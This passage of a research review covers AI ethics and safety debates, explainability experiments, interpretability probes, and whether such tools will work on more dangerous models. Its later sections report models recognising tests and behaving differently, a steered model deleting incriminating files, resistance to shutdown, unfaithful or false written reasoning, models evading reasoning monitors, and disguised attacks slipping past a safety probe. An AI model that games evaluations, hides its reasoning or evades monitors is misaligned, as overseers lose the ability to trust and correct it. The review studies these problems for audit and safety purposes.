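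That goes too far, because the claim is often about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, compares the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can rate both worries highly, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both, and a doctoral student writes only one thesis. To find out whether concern about existential risk has drawn money and people away from work on present harms, researchers would need grant records, job histories and regulators' work plans from before and after 2023, and a way to separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

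### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They worried that equating AI safety with existential risk would put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt the existential risk to resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the kind of risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included much of the research on explaining models. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the kind of engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, but they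 don't want people to stop studying existential risk.

Their method partly explains this result. They searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and researchers who study noisy data often describe their work as making models robust. They stopped searching on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and all the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review therefore shows that a large body of safety research doesn't depend on fears of extinction, but it can't show what share of all safety research this is or whether one kind of work has displaced another.

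This research also may not serve the people DAIR wants to protect. A classifier that handles wrong labels better doesn't help an artist whose work a company took without permission. Much near-term research is about making products reliable, and a reliable product can still exploit workers or concentrate power.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the camps cooperate on policy through what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who disagree about principles back the same measure for their own reasons and leave the principles unsettled. They think this makes sense when the deeper disagreement won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. This resembles Baum's proposal to find actions that both camps can support, but Stix and Maas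 say more about how such agreements fail.

Stix and Maas give the example of a rule against using AI to manipulate what people see and believe. Someone concerned with present harms might support it because companies already use personal data to influence customers, while a longtermist might support it because a government could one day use the same methods to fix its values in place for ever. Stix and Maas also suggest limits on military AI, measures against disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

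Stix and Maas argue that a united group has more influence, and compare two episodes from the history of science. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and, in their view, missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. These cases make the argument plausible, but two chosen examples can't show how often unity succeeds.

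Such an agreement can break down when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. If the two sides settle too quickly on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. They may also end up agreeing only on words. Unlike a certification scheme with named tests, a statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want these agreements to stay close to specific measures.

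DAIR and long-term safety researchers could campaign together for a duty to keep records and then oppose each other over who may read them. DAIR wants companies to document their training data and model designs, and an auditor looking for hidden goals would want those records too. But DAIR also wants companies to disclose them. A long-term researcher might fear that publishing the design of a very capable model would help others build one without safeguards, and might want only auditors to see it.

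The pause letter is a discouraging example of two sides agreeing on a measure without becoming allies. DAIR and the letter both supported watermarking, but the four researchers still attacked the letter because they objected to its reasons and to the people it seemed to put in charge.

Casper called it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that long-term researchers provoke more backlash by ignoring near-term work, but his evidence was a number of conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. DAIR's reply fits his account in part, since one of its main complaints is that the letter ignored present harms. Häggström's experience fits it less well. He expected to find each side telling the other to step back, but found that these demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, while the safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever objected to ethics work itself. (They could still have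 been ignoring it.)

Christiano also offered no data for his worry about a backlash from annoyed chatbot users. Some readers of Casper's post went further than he did. One argued that the people to influence are those building AI, many of whom regard critics of bias as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so existential-risk researchers should keep their distance from those critics. Casper had written that there was virtually no downside to being more popular, but the commenter thought that becoming more popular with one group can alienate another. Nobody seems to have measured which group matters more.

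The evidence about the general public is slightly better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They cite evidence that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested their own messages to check this. Campaigners worried about extinction could use that finding to gain supporters. But people who join because they fear for their jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, and they may feel used if the campaign then asks them to support a pause in training larger models.

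## How well explanations serve debugging and trust today

Explainability counts as dual-benefit work only if it helps somebody today. Its supporters mostly have in mind developers, who could use explanations to find faults in a model, and users, who could use them to decide when to believe it. Researchers have run experiments with both groups.

### How an explanation can expose a fault

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model does very well in tests, but only because it has learned to recognise a tag that one clinic prints on its X-rays. That clinic treats mostly arthritis patients, so the tag predicts the diagnosis. In a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the model would miss people with arthritis.

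An engineer who knows nothing about the tag could make a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influence the model's diagnosis. If the map highlights the tag and not the knee, she can paste the tag onto X-rays of healthy knees and count how often the diagnosis changes. If it usually changes, she can remove the tags from the training images and retrain the model.

A version of this example appears in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). Such faults occur in practice. For example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the picture.

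The map only gives the engineer the idea of testing the tag. She shows that the model relies on it by pasting it onto other X-rays, which she could have done without a map if she had thought of it. So a map is most valuable when it draws attention to a cue that nobody suspected. It can do this only if it depends on what the model has learned, and if the engineer notices the cue and realises that it shouldn't matter.

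### Tests of saliency maps

Some popular saliency maps turned out to depend very little on what the model had learned. The simplest kind uses the gradient

∂S/∂x

where S is the model's score for an answer such as "bird" and x is the brightness of a pixel. It measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods add further steps to make the picture cleaner.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the network recognises birds should change completely.

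The plain gradient map changed, as did the map from a method called GradCAM. But two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same picture however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. An engineer using either would have seen a convincing outline of the bird whether or not the model worked. The pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

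Integrated gradients, another common method, was harder to judge. People could still make out the bird after the researchers randomised several layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise wrong answers. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible enough to fool an analyst.

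These tests identify useless maps, but a map that passes them may still not help anyone find a fault. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this more directly. They planted a cue in the training images: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images made it switch to the answer linked to that cue more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

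Saliency maps could confirm that a faulty model relied on a tag or stripes in the images if the researcher already suspected this and chose images that contained the cue. They did much worse when the cue was a blur. They also tended to highlight the tag even when the model was sound and ignored it, so an engineer might have spent days trying to fix a fault that didn't exist.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

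| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned somewhat more doubtful about faulty models, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale, which does not amount to catching the fault. The group that saw influential training images gave sound and faulty models the same rating. Only people who had been warned and saw the importance of named concepts, such as stripes, tended to reject the faulty model. That method can measure a concept only after someone has named it.

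*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when nobody knows the cue in advance, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some of them. Newer tools can also reveal surprises. For example, Smith and colleagues' sparse autoencoder led them to notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions. These image methods are all several years old, so their failures are weak evidence about interpretability today. But part of the difficulty of recognising an unexpected cue lies with the person looking, and a better tool may not remove that part.

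### Finding out why a model invents facts

Researchers have since produced a more detailed diagnosis of a fault in language models that users care about. A chatbot that has no information about a basketball player may make up his birthplace, and a developer would like to know why it gave that answer instead of "I don't know".

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small open models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for components that were active on one group and not the other. Each component's score for detecting unknown things was

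(share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

The researchers ranked each component by its worst score across the four types, to avoid choosing one that worked only for films, for example. The best "unknown" component was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men", while a "known" component was active on Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men". The components also behaved as expected on songs released after the models' training data ended.

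The researchers then changed the signals while asking the chat version of a model with two billion weights 100 questions about unknown things. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline to answer almost every time, far more often than strengthening randomly chosen components did. Strengthening the "known" signal made it decline slightly less often and, in one example, invent an answer about a made-up player. The effects were weaker on two larger models.

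They also found part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads normally move facts from the name to the point where the model answers. When the "unknown" signal was strong, these heads attended less to the name. Models may therefore invent facts partly because they wrongly treat a name as familiar and answer as if they had facts to fetch.

This advances understanding, and a company might use it to design better training data, but it doesn't yet fix the problem. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" signal on a question about a famous player, the model declined to answer that question too. A company can already make a chatbot decline every question, but it needs a way to make the chatbot decline only when its answer would be wrong.

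For that purpose, they looked for a separate signal of uncertainty just before the model answered. The best component's activity distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That could help a developer choose answers to check, but it would miss many errors. Most comparisons in this work are with random components, so they show that the signals matter but not that sparse autoencoders find them better than a plain probe would. Obeso and colleagues' later probes for invented names need labelled examples but no explanation of why the model invents things.

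### Probes in products

Probes are the interpretability tool with the clearest use in products so far, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that built them.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to find personal data in messages that customers send to Rakuten's AI agents. Rakuten wants to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails before it processes the messages further. A probe on a small language model's activations classifies each token in a message as personal data or not. For privacy reasons, Goodfire couldn't train the probe on real messages, so it trained on artificial ones and tested on real ones.

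According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the probe scored 96% on a measure that combines how many of the flagged items really are personal data with how many of the real ones the probe finds. The same small model scored only 51% when Goodfire asked it in words to do the task. Much larger models did about as well as the probe when Goodfire asked them, but they cost 10 to 500 times as much. (The Goodfire page that advertises the project gives 15 to 500 times.)

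However, Goodfire also fine-tuned for the task a language model considerably smaller than the one it was probing. This conventional alternative matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding at least half of the item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges this and says some companies should simply fine-tune. In favour of probes, it argues that a company already running one can add others at very little cost without affecting the existing ones, whereas retraining a detector for a new task may make it worse at the old one.

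The probe that Rakuten adopted takes the components of a sparse autoencoder as input instead of raw activations. It did better than ordinary probes on real messages, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues generally found the opposite. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large difference between artificial and real messages and the amount of Japanese text. On English messages alone, Goodfire's ordinary probes did at least as well. A summary of an interview with Goodfire staff on the podcast Latent Space also lists personal data among the tasks where such components sometimes do worse than raw activations. The Rakuten result is therefore a good reason to try a sparse autoencoder on a new task, but not to expect it to do better than ordinary probes.

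Google's probes for Gemini have to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble requests from people defending their systems. Long prompts make detection harder still. An ordinary linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a 100-token attack hidden in a million tokens of harmless code makes up only one ten-thousandth of the tokens averaged. Kramár and colleagues found that such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute an attack. It missed 3%, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

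The researchers compared their probes with language models asked to classify the same prompts. They made the disguised attacks by having Gemini 2.5 Pro work each attack into a story. The overall error in the table weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on harmless security questions |
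|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary linear probe | 6.2% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |

One chart's caption describes the improved probes as better than language models, but the overall errors support that only for Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three models. The selected probe came close to the other two at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe passed the 8% of cases where its confidence was lowest to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

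Google's use of such probes in Gemini is strong evidence that a large company finds them worth running. But the error rates come from prepared tests, so they don't measure how many real attacks the probes stop. An attacker who disguises a request would get past the selected probe about two times in five.

A probe of this kind is a detector, and it can be useful even if nobody understands why it flags something. Rakuten's customers and people who ask Gemini about security receive no explanations. Defenders of interpretability can fairly count these products as successes for methods that read a model's internals, but the products are much weaker evidence that explanations help people.

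### A fault that developers fixed without looking inside

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a case that troubles him as an interpretability researcher. OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its answers, and OpenAI looked for the causes with informal analysis, then fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody discovered the problem or its solution by studying the model's internal mechanisms.

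Potts doesn't think this means the field is useless. He points out that as early as 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method they had developed to find a better image classifier than any before it. He also wants to count informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, and by that standard interpretability did help with GPT-4o. But a definition that broad would include much of what any competent developer already does.

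If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, Potts would rely mostly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise. His reason for studying a model's internals is therefore closer to an auditor's than to that of a developer who needs to fix a faulty chatbot now.

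### More trust and better-placed trust

Companies often hope that explanations will make people trust AI. That trust is good for people only when the advice they trust is correct. For example, a doctor who trusts a system enough to accept every recommendation will also accept its mistakes.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, users accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Since there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The share of cases in which users are correct is therefore

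qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

where q is how often the AI is right, a is how often users accept its right answers, and b is how often they accept its wrong ones. The table compares this with two kinds of explanation.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All advice accepted | Users correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| Explanations that make all advice more convincing | 95% | 90% | 94% | 78% |
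| Explanations that help only with right answers | 95% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

A company that measured only how often users took the AI's advice would prefer the convincing explanations, even though they do not change users' accuracy. Users could reach 80% accuracy by accepting all of the AI's advice without reading it.

An explanation raises accuracy when it leads people to accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. At q = 0.8, right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so accuracy falls only if acceptance of wrong answers rises by more than four times as many percentage points as acceptance of right answers. In the table, acceptance rises by 40 points for wrong answers and 10 points for right ones, so the two effects cancel.

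The more accurate the AI, the more easily blind trust looks like an improvement. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and nothing else changes. The convincing explanations would raise users' accuracy from about 83% to 91%, but users would catch only one in ten of the AI's mistakes instead of half. That could be worthwhile for sorting email but disastrous for detecting tumours, if a missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm.

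### Experiments with users

This problem affected many early experiments that seemed to favour explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI was usually much better than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone got 87%. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results.

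Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people took part under each set of conditions. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

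On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so working together helped. Those who also saw explanations got 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.24). Judging by the spread of scores, explanations are unlikely to add even one percentage point on this task. They didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

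The reason was much like the one in the illustration. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found its mistakes there easy to spot, which may have taught participants to be more careful.

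The researchers also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. It argued for one answer when confidence was high and added the case for the alternative when confidence was low. People became less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended, but knowing that the advice was doubtful didn't tell them the right answer, and they didn't get significantly more answers right.

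To test better explanations, Bansal and colleagues had a member of their team highlight the most convincing phrases in the reviews, but accuracy still didn't improve significantly. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations in the changing format found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would have concluded that the explanations worked.

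Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

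Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. That may go too far, because the experiments they compared also differed in many other ways, and there were too few to check whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. A randomised comparison like Bansal and colleagues' is better evidence about explanations themselves, although it covers only a few tasks.

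Who was better at the task did matter. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's 73%.

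This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that explanations will let ordinary users supervise AI that knows more than they do. The experiments mostly predate chatbots that write their own fluent explanations. Users can now ask these chatbots follow-up questions, which might help. The closest equivalent in Bansal and colleagues' work is the set of law questions, for which one of the researchers wrote a reasonable-sounding argument for each wrong answer. Participants had some trouble resisting those arguments, and a language model can produce similar ones for any answer it gives.

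Explanations may help people more when they know something the AI doesn't. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study read the same reviews and questions as the AI, so they could already see anything it highlighted. The refused loan applicant could recognise the wrong payment because she knew which ones she had missed. She could do this without judging the model's reasoning or being persuaded to trust it.

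## Whether tools built on today's models will work on more dangerous ones

The long-term case for explainability holds only if tools that work on today's models also work on models that could do far more harm. Casper argued only that a tool for catching treacherous models would also find ordinary bugs. An auditor needs the reverse to be true, but a tool that finds ordinary bugs may well miss a treacherous model.

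### How a tool could stop working

A method can fail simply because the model is bigger. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, describes the excitement in 2023 when researchers found a component that seemed to mean "God" in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. Results on real language models were much messier. Different teams mapping the same model got different maps, and a "God" component might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. According to Google DeepMind, models also often compensate when researchers disable a part, which can make an important part look unimportant.

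Simpler tools have scaled better to larger models. Google runs probes in Gemini, and the subtraction method that MacDiarmid and colleagues used on a research model has since worked on a leading commercial model.

A tool could also stop working when a model's design changes. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm over the partly "looped" architecture of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. An ordinary language model writes something after every pass through its layers, so a long chain of reasoning has to go through text that people can read. In a looped model, the activations go through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. This can cut the computing power needed by 50% to 90%, but the reasoning inside the loop produces no text.

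OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Probes could still read the activations of such a model, but someone would have to retrain them. A layer that runs several times may also represent different things on each pass, which could make a detector fitted to only one pass less reliable.

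Even if a tool keeps working, the evidence that it works may be misleading. A model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test, or write out reasoning that omits what produced its answer. The misbehaving models that researchers build to practise on may also be much easier to catch than a model that learned to deceive people without anyone intending it.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

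Models' ability to recognise tests became a practical problem in 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented situations in which it could do something unethical and probably get away with it. In one, the model works as an assistant at a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A scan will soon uncover this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

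Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these situations and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be facing a test.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate u. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of

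(1 − a)u

With a at 80% and u at 8%, they should expect 1.6 bad actions in 100 trials, and about one time in five they would see none at all. If the same model suspected a test only 10% of the time in real use, it would misbehave there at a rate of 7.2%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

To find out how much the recognition mattered, Anthropic's researchers first compared the finished model with a version saved near the start of the later stages of training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and looked for the components whose activity had increased most on the tests. Several had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". For the 100 situations, the researchers measured this activity only while the model was reading, so it couldn't be a response to something the model had written.

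They then tried to suppress the recognition by steering. They collected 14 directions that might represent it, ten from the autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They reran the tests while steering the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

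All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8–9% of situations, and most of the other directions either raised the rate to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. The table includes two further sets of tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
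| 100 invented situations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Google DeepMind says steering revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%, and that the original tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment. The system card supports a weaker conclusion. The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 steering directions, and the researchers set the steering strength to produce the largest visible effect without garbling the output, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The steered model also did no worse than Sonnet 4. In the tests on financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested and never misbehaved, with or without steering, so at least some of its good behaviour probably didn't depend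 on spotting tests.

The researchers repeated the experiment on the version of the model from early in the later stage of training. When steered, that version misbehaved more than the steered finished model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that part of the improvement during training came from the model recognising tests, but that the model had also really become better behaved.

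### Did steering reveal the behaviour or cause it?

Steering puts a model into a state that it might never reach by itself, so the steered model's misbehaviour may not show what it is really like. It may have misbehaved because it stopped suspecting a test, or because the steering damaged its judgement.

To check whether steering was just causing general damage, the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder components. These reduced mentions of tests less than the directions under study did and caused no bad actions, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. But the control was a better match for the other autoencoder directions, which were as strong as the random ones, than for the directions from pairs of prompts, which varied in strength. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a pair of prompts.

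A direction could also mix two concepts. If the direction for "this is a test" also contained some of "behave ethically", removing it would make the model less ethical, and the result wouldn't show how recognising a test affects its behaviour. Comparisons with random directions can't rule this out. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but acknowledges that it is possible.

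The example about the students shows how hard it is to tell. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers used steering to suppress the idea that it was being tested, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing the deletion. This was odd, because unsteered models usually reason about such an act first. Perhaps the model had silently recognised the test when it ran without steering. Or perhaps the steering made it carry out whatever actions were available without thinking about them.

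The researchers therefore also took 1,000 unsteered responses from the early version and checked whether the activity of the "fake" and "fictional" components predicted which ones were bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test thus seems to affect behaviour even without steering, though it explains only a small part of why the model behaves well in some responses and badly in others.

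Hua, who works on a similar project, has trained models to act differently when they are being tested. This makes the experiment cleaner because the researchers know how the model behaves outside tests and can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or a new one. The drawback is that the researchers created the difference themselves.

The audit doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was scheming, since recognising a test might simply prompt a model to apply its principles. Either way, an auditor can't take good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one group of tests because the model so often recognised them, according to a system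 card passage that Willison quotes.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests. The company wrote that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in a situation it has identified as fake probably wouldn't be enough to predict what it does in a real one.

### The hidden-goal game and the shutdown study

Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment, which Amodei cited in 2025, is the closest thing so far to a practice run of the auditor's job. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the automatic grader that developers use in training, including odd habits that the grader supposedly liked, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams that knew nothing about this goal then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only send it messages,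 as a customer would, and did not find it.

An obvious criticism is that the training data revealed the answer. It included documents describing the grader's supposed preferences, so a team could make a lot of progress by searching for text about them. A model that picked up a hidden goal by accident wouldn't have such documents in its training data. Comparison with the fourth team doesn't answer this criticism, because that team lacked both the model's internals and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed.

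Later work partly answers this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested the tool that describes a model's activations in words. During training, a second model rebuilds the activations from the description, and the better they match the originals, the more information the description must contain. AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. So examining a model's internals can be enough to find a flaw, at least when somebody planted the flaw and the model isn't trying to defeat the tool.

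The study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown needed no such tools. The researchers used the model's written reasoning to decide how to reword the prompt, then used the reworded prompt to test their explanation. This test did not rely on the reasoning being honest. But with a model that wrote down less, they might have had to test many explanations, and a model that recognised the test might have complied for that reason alone.

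### How much written reasoning leaves out

Models were already leaving important things out of their written reasoning in 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for them.

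A model that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily lying about it, though. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to the explanations that had failed the hint test, more than half passed for some models.

The reasoning of newer models seems to be getting less useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, and it can sometimes avoid detection when testers tell it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But it also says the results make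 it important to develop audits that don't depend on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's report on the next version, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that model was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising tests.

Worse monitoring also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), flags would halve with no change in behaviour. The real effect is probably much smaller, since monitors can see actions as well as reasoning. But only a method that doesn't depend on the model's writing could establish whether Astra actually behaved better.

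Seeing a model's reasoning sometimes even makes a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. The institute points out that models from one family may share blind spots. Plausible explanations in the reasoning might also have led the monitor to pass violations it would otherwise have flagged. Exame notes that reading the reasoning helped in other experiments, so this result may not apply to other setups.

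It also reports OpenAI's figures on how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. They wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real coding work that OpenAI analysed. In the earlier formula, a is therefore far higher in testing than in use, at least for that test. The figures exclude any suspicions the models didn't write down.

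### Reading the words a model doesn't write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool for finding the other suspicions. The tool, called the "Jacobian lens", estimates how strongly a model's current activations push it towards saying each word in its vocabulary, now or later.

Let h be the activations at one layer, and h_final those at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers calculate

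J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change in h would affect the end of the computation. They average over 1,000 text samples to find out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one particular text. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every word. The result is a ranked list of words. When the model reads "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", for example, the list includes "spider", although that word appears neither in the question nor in the answer.

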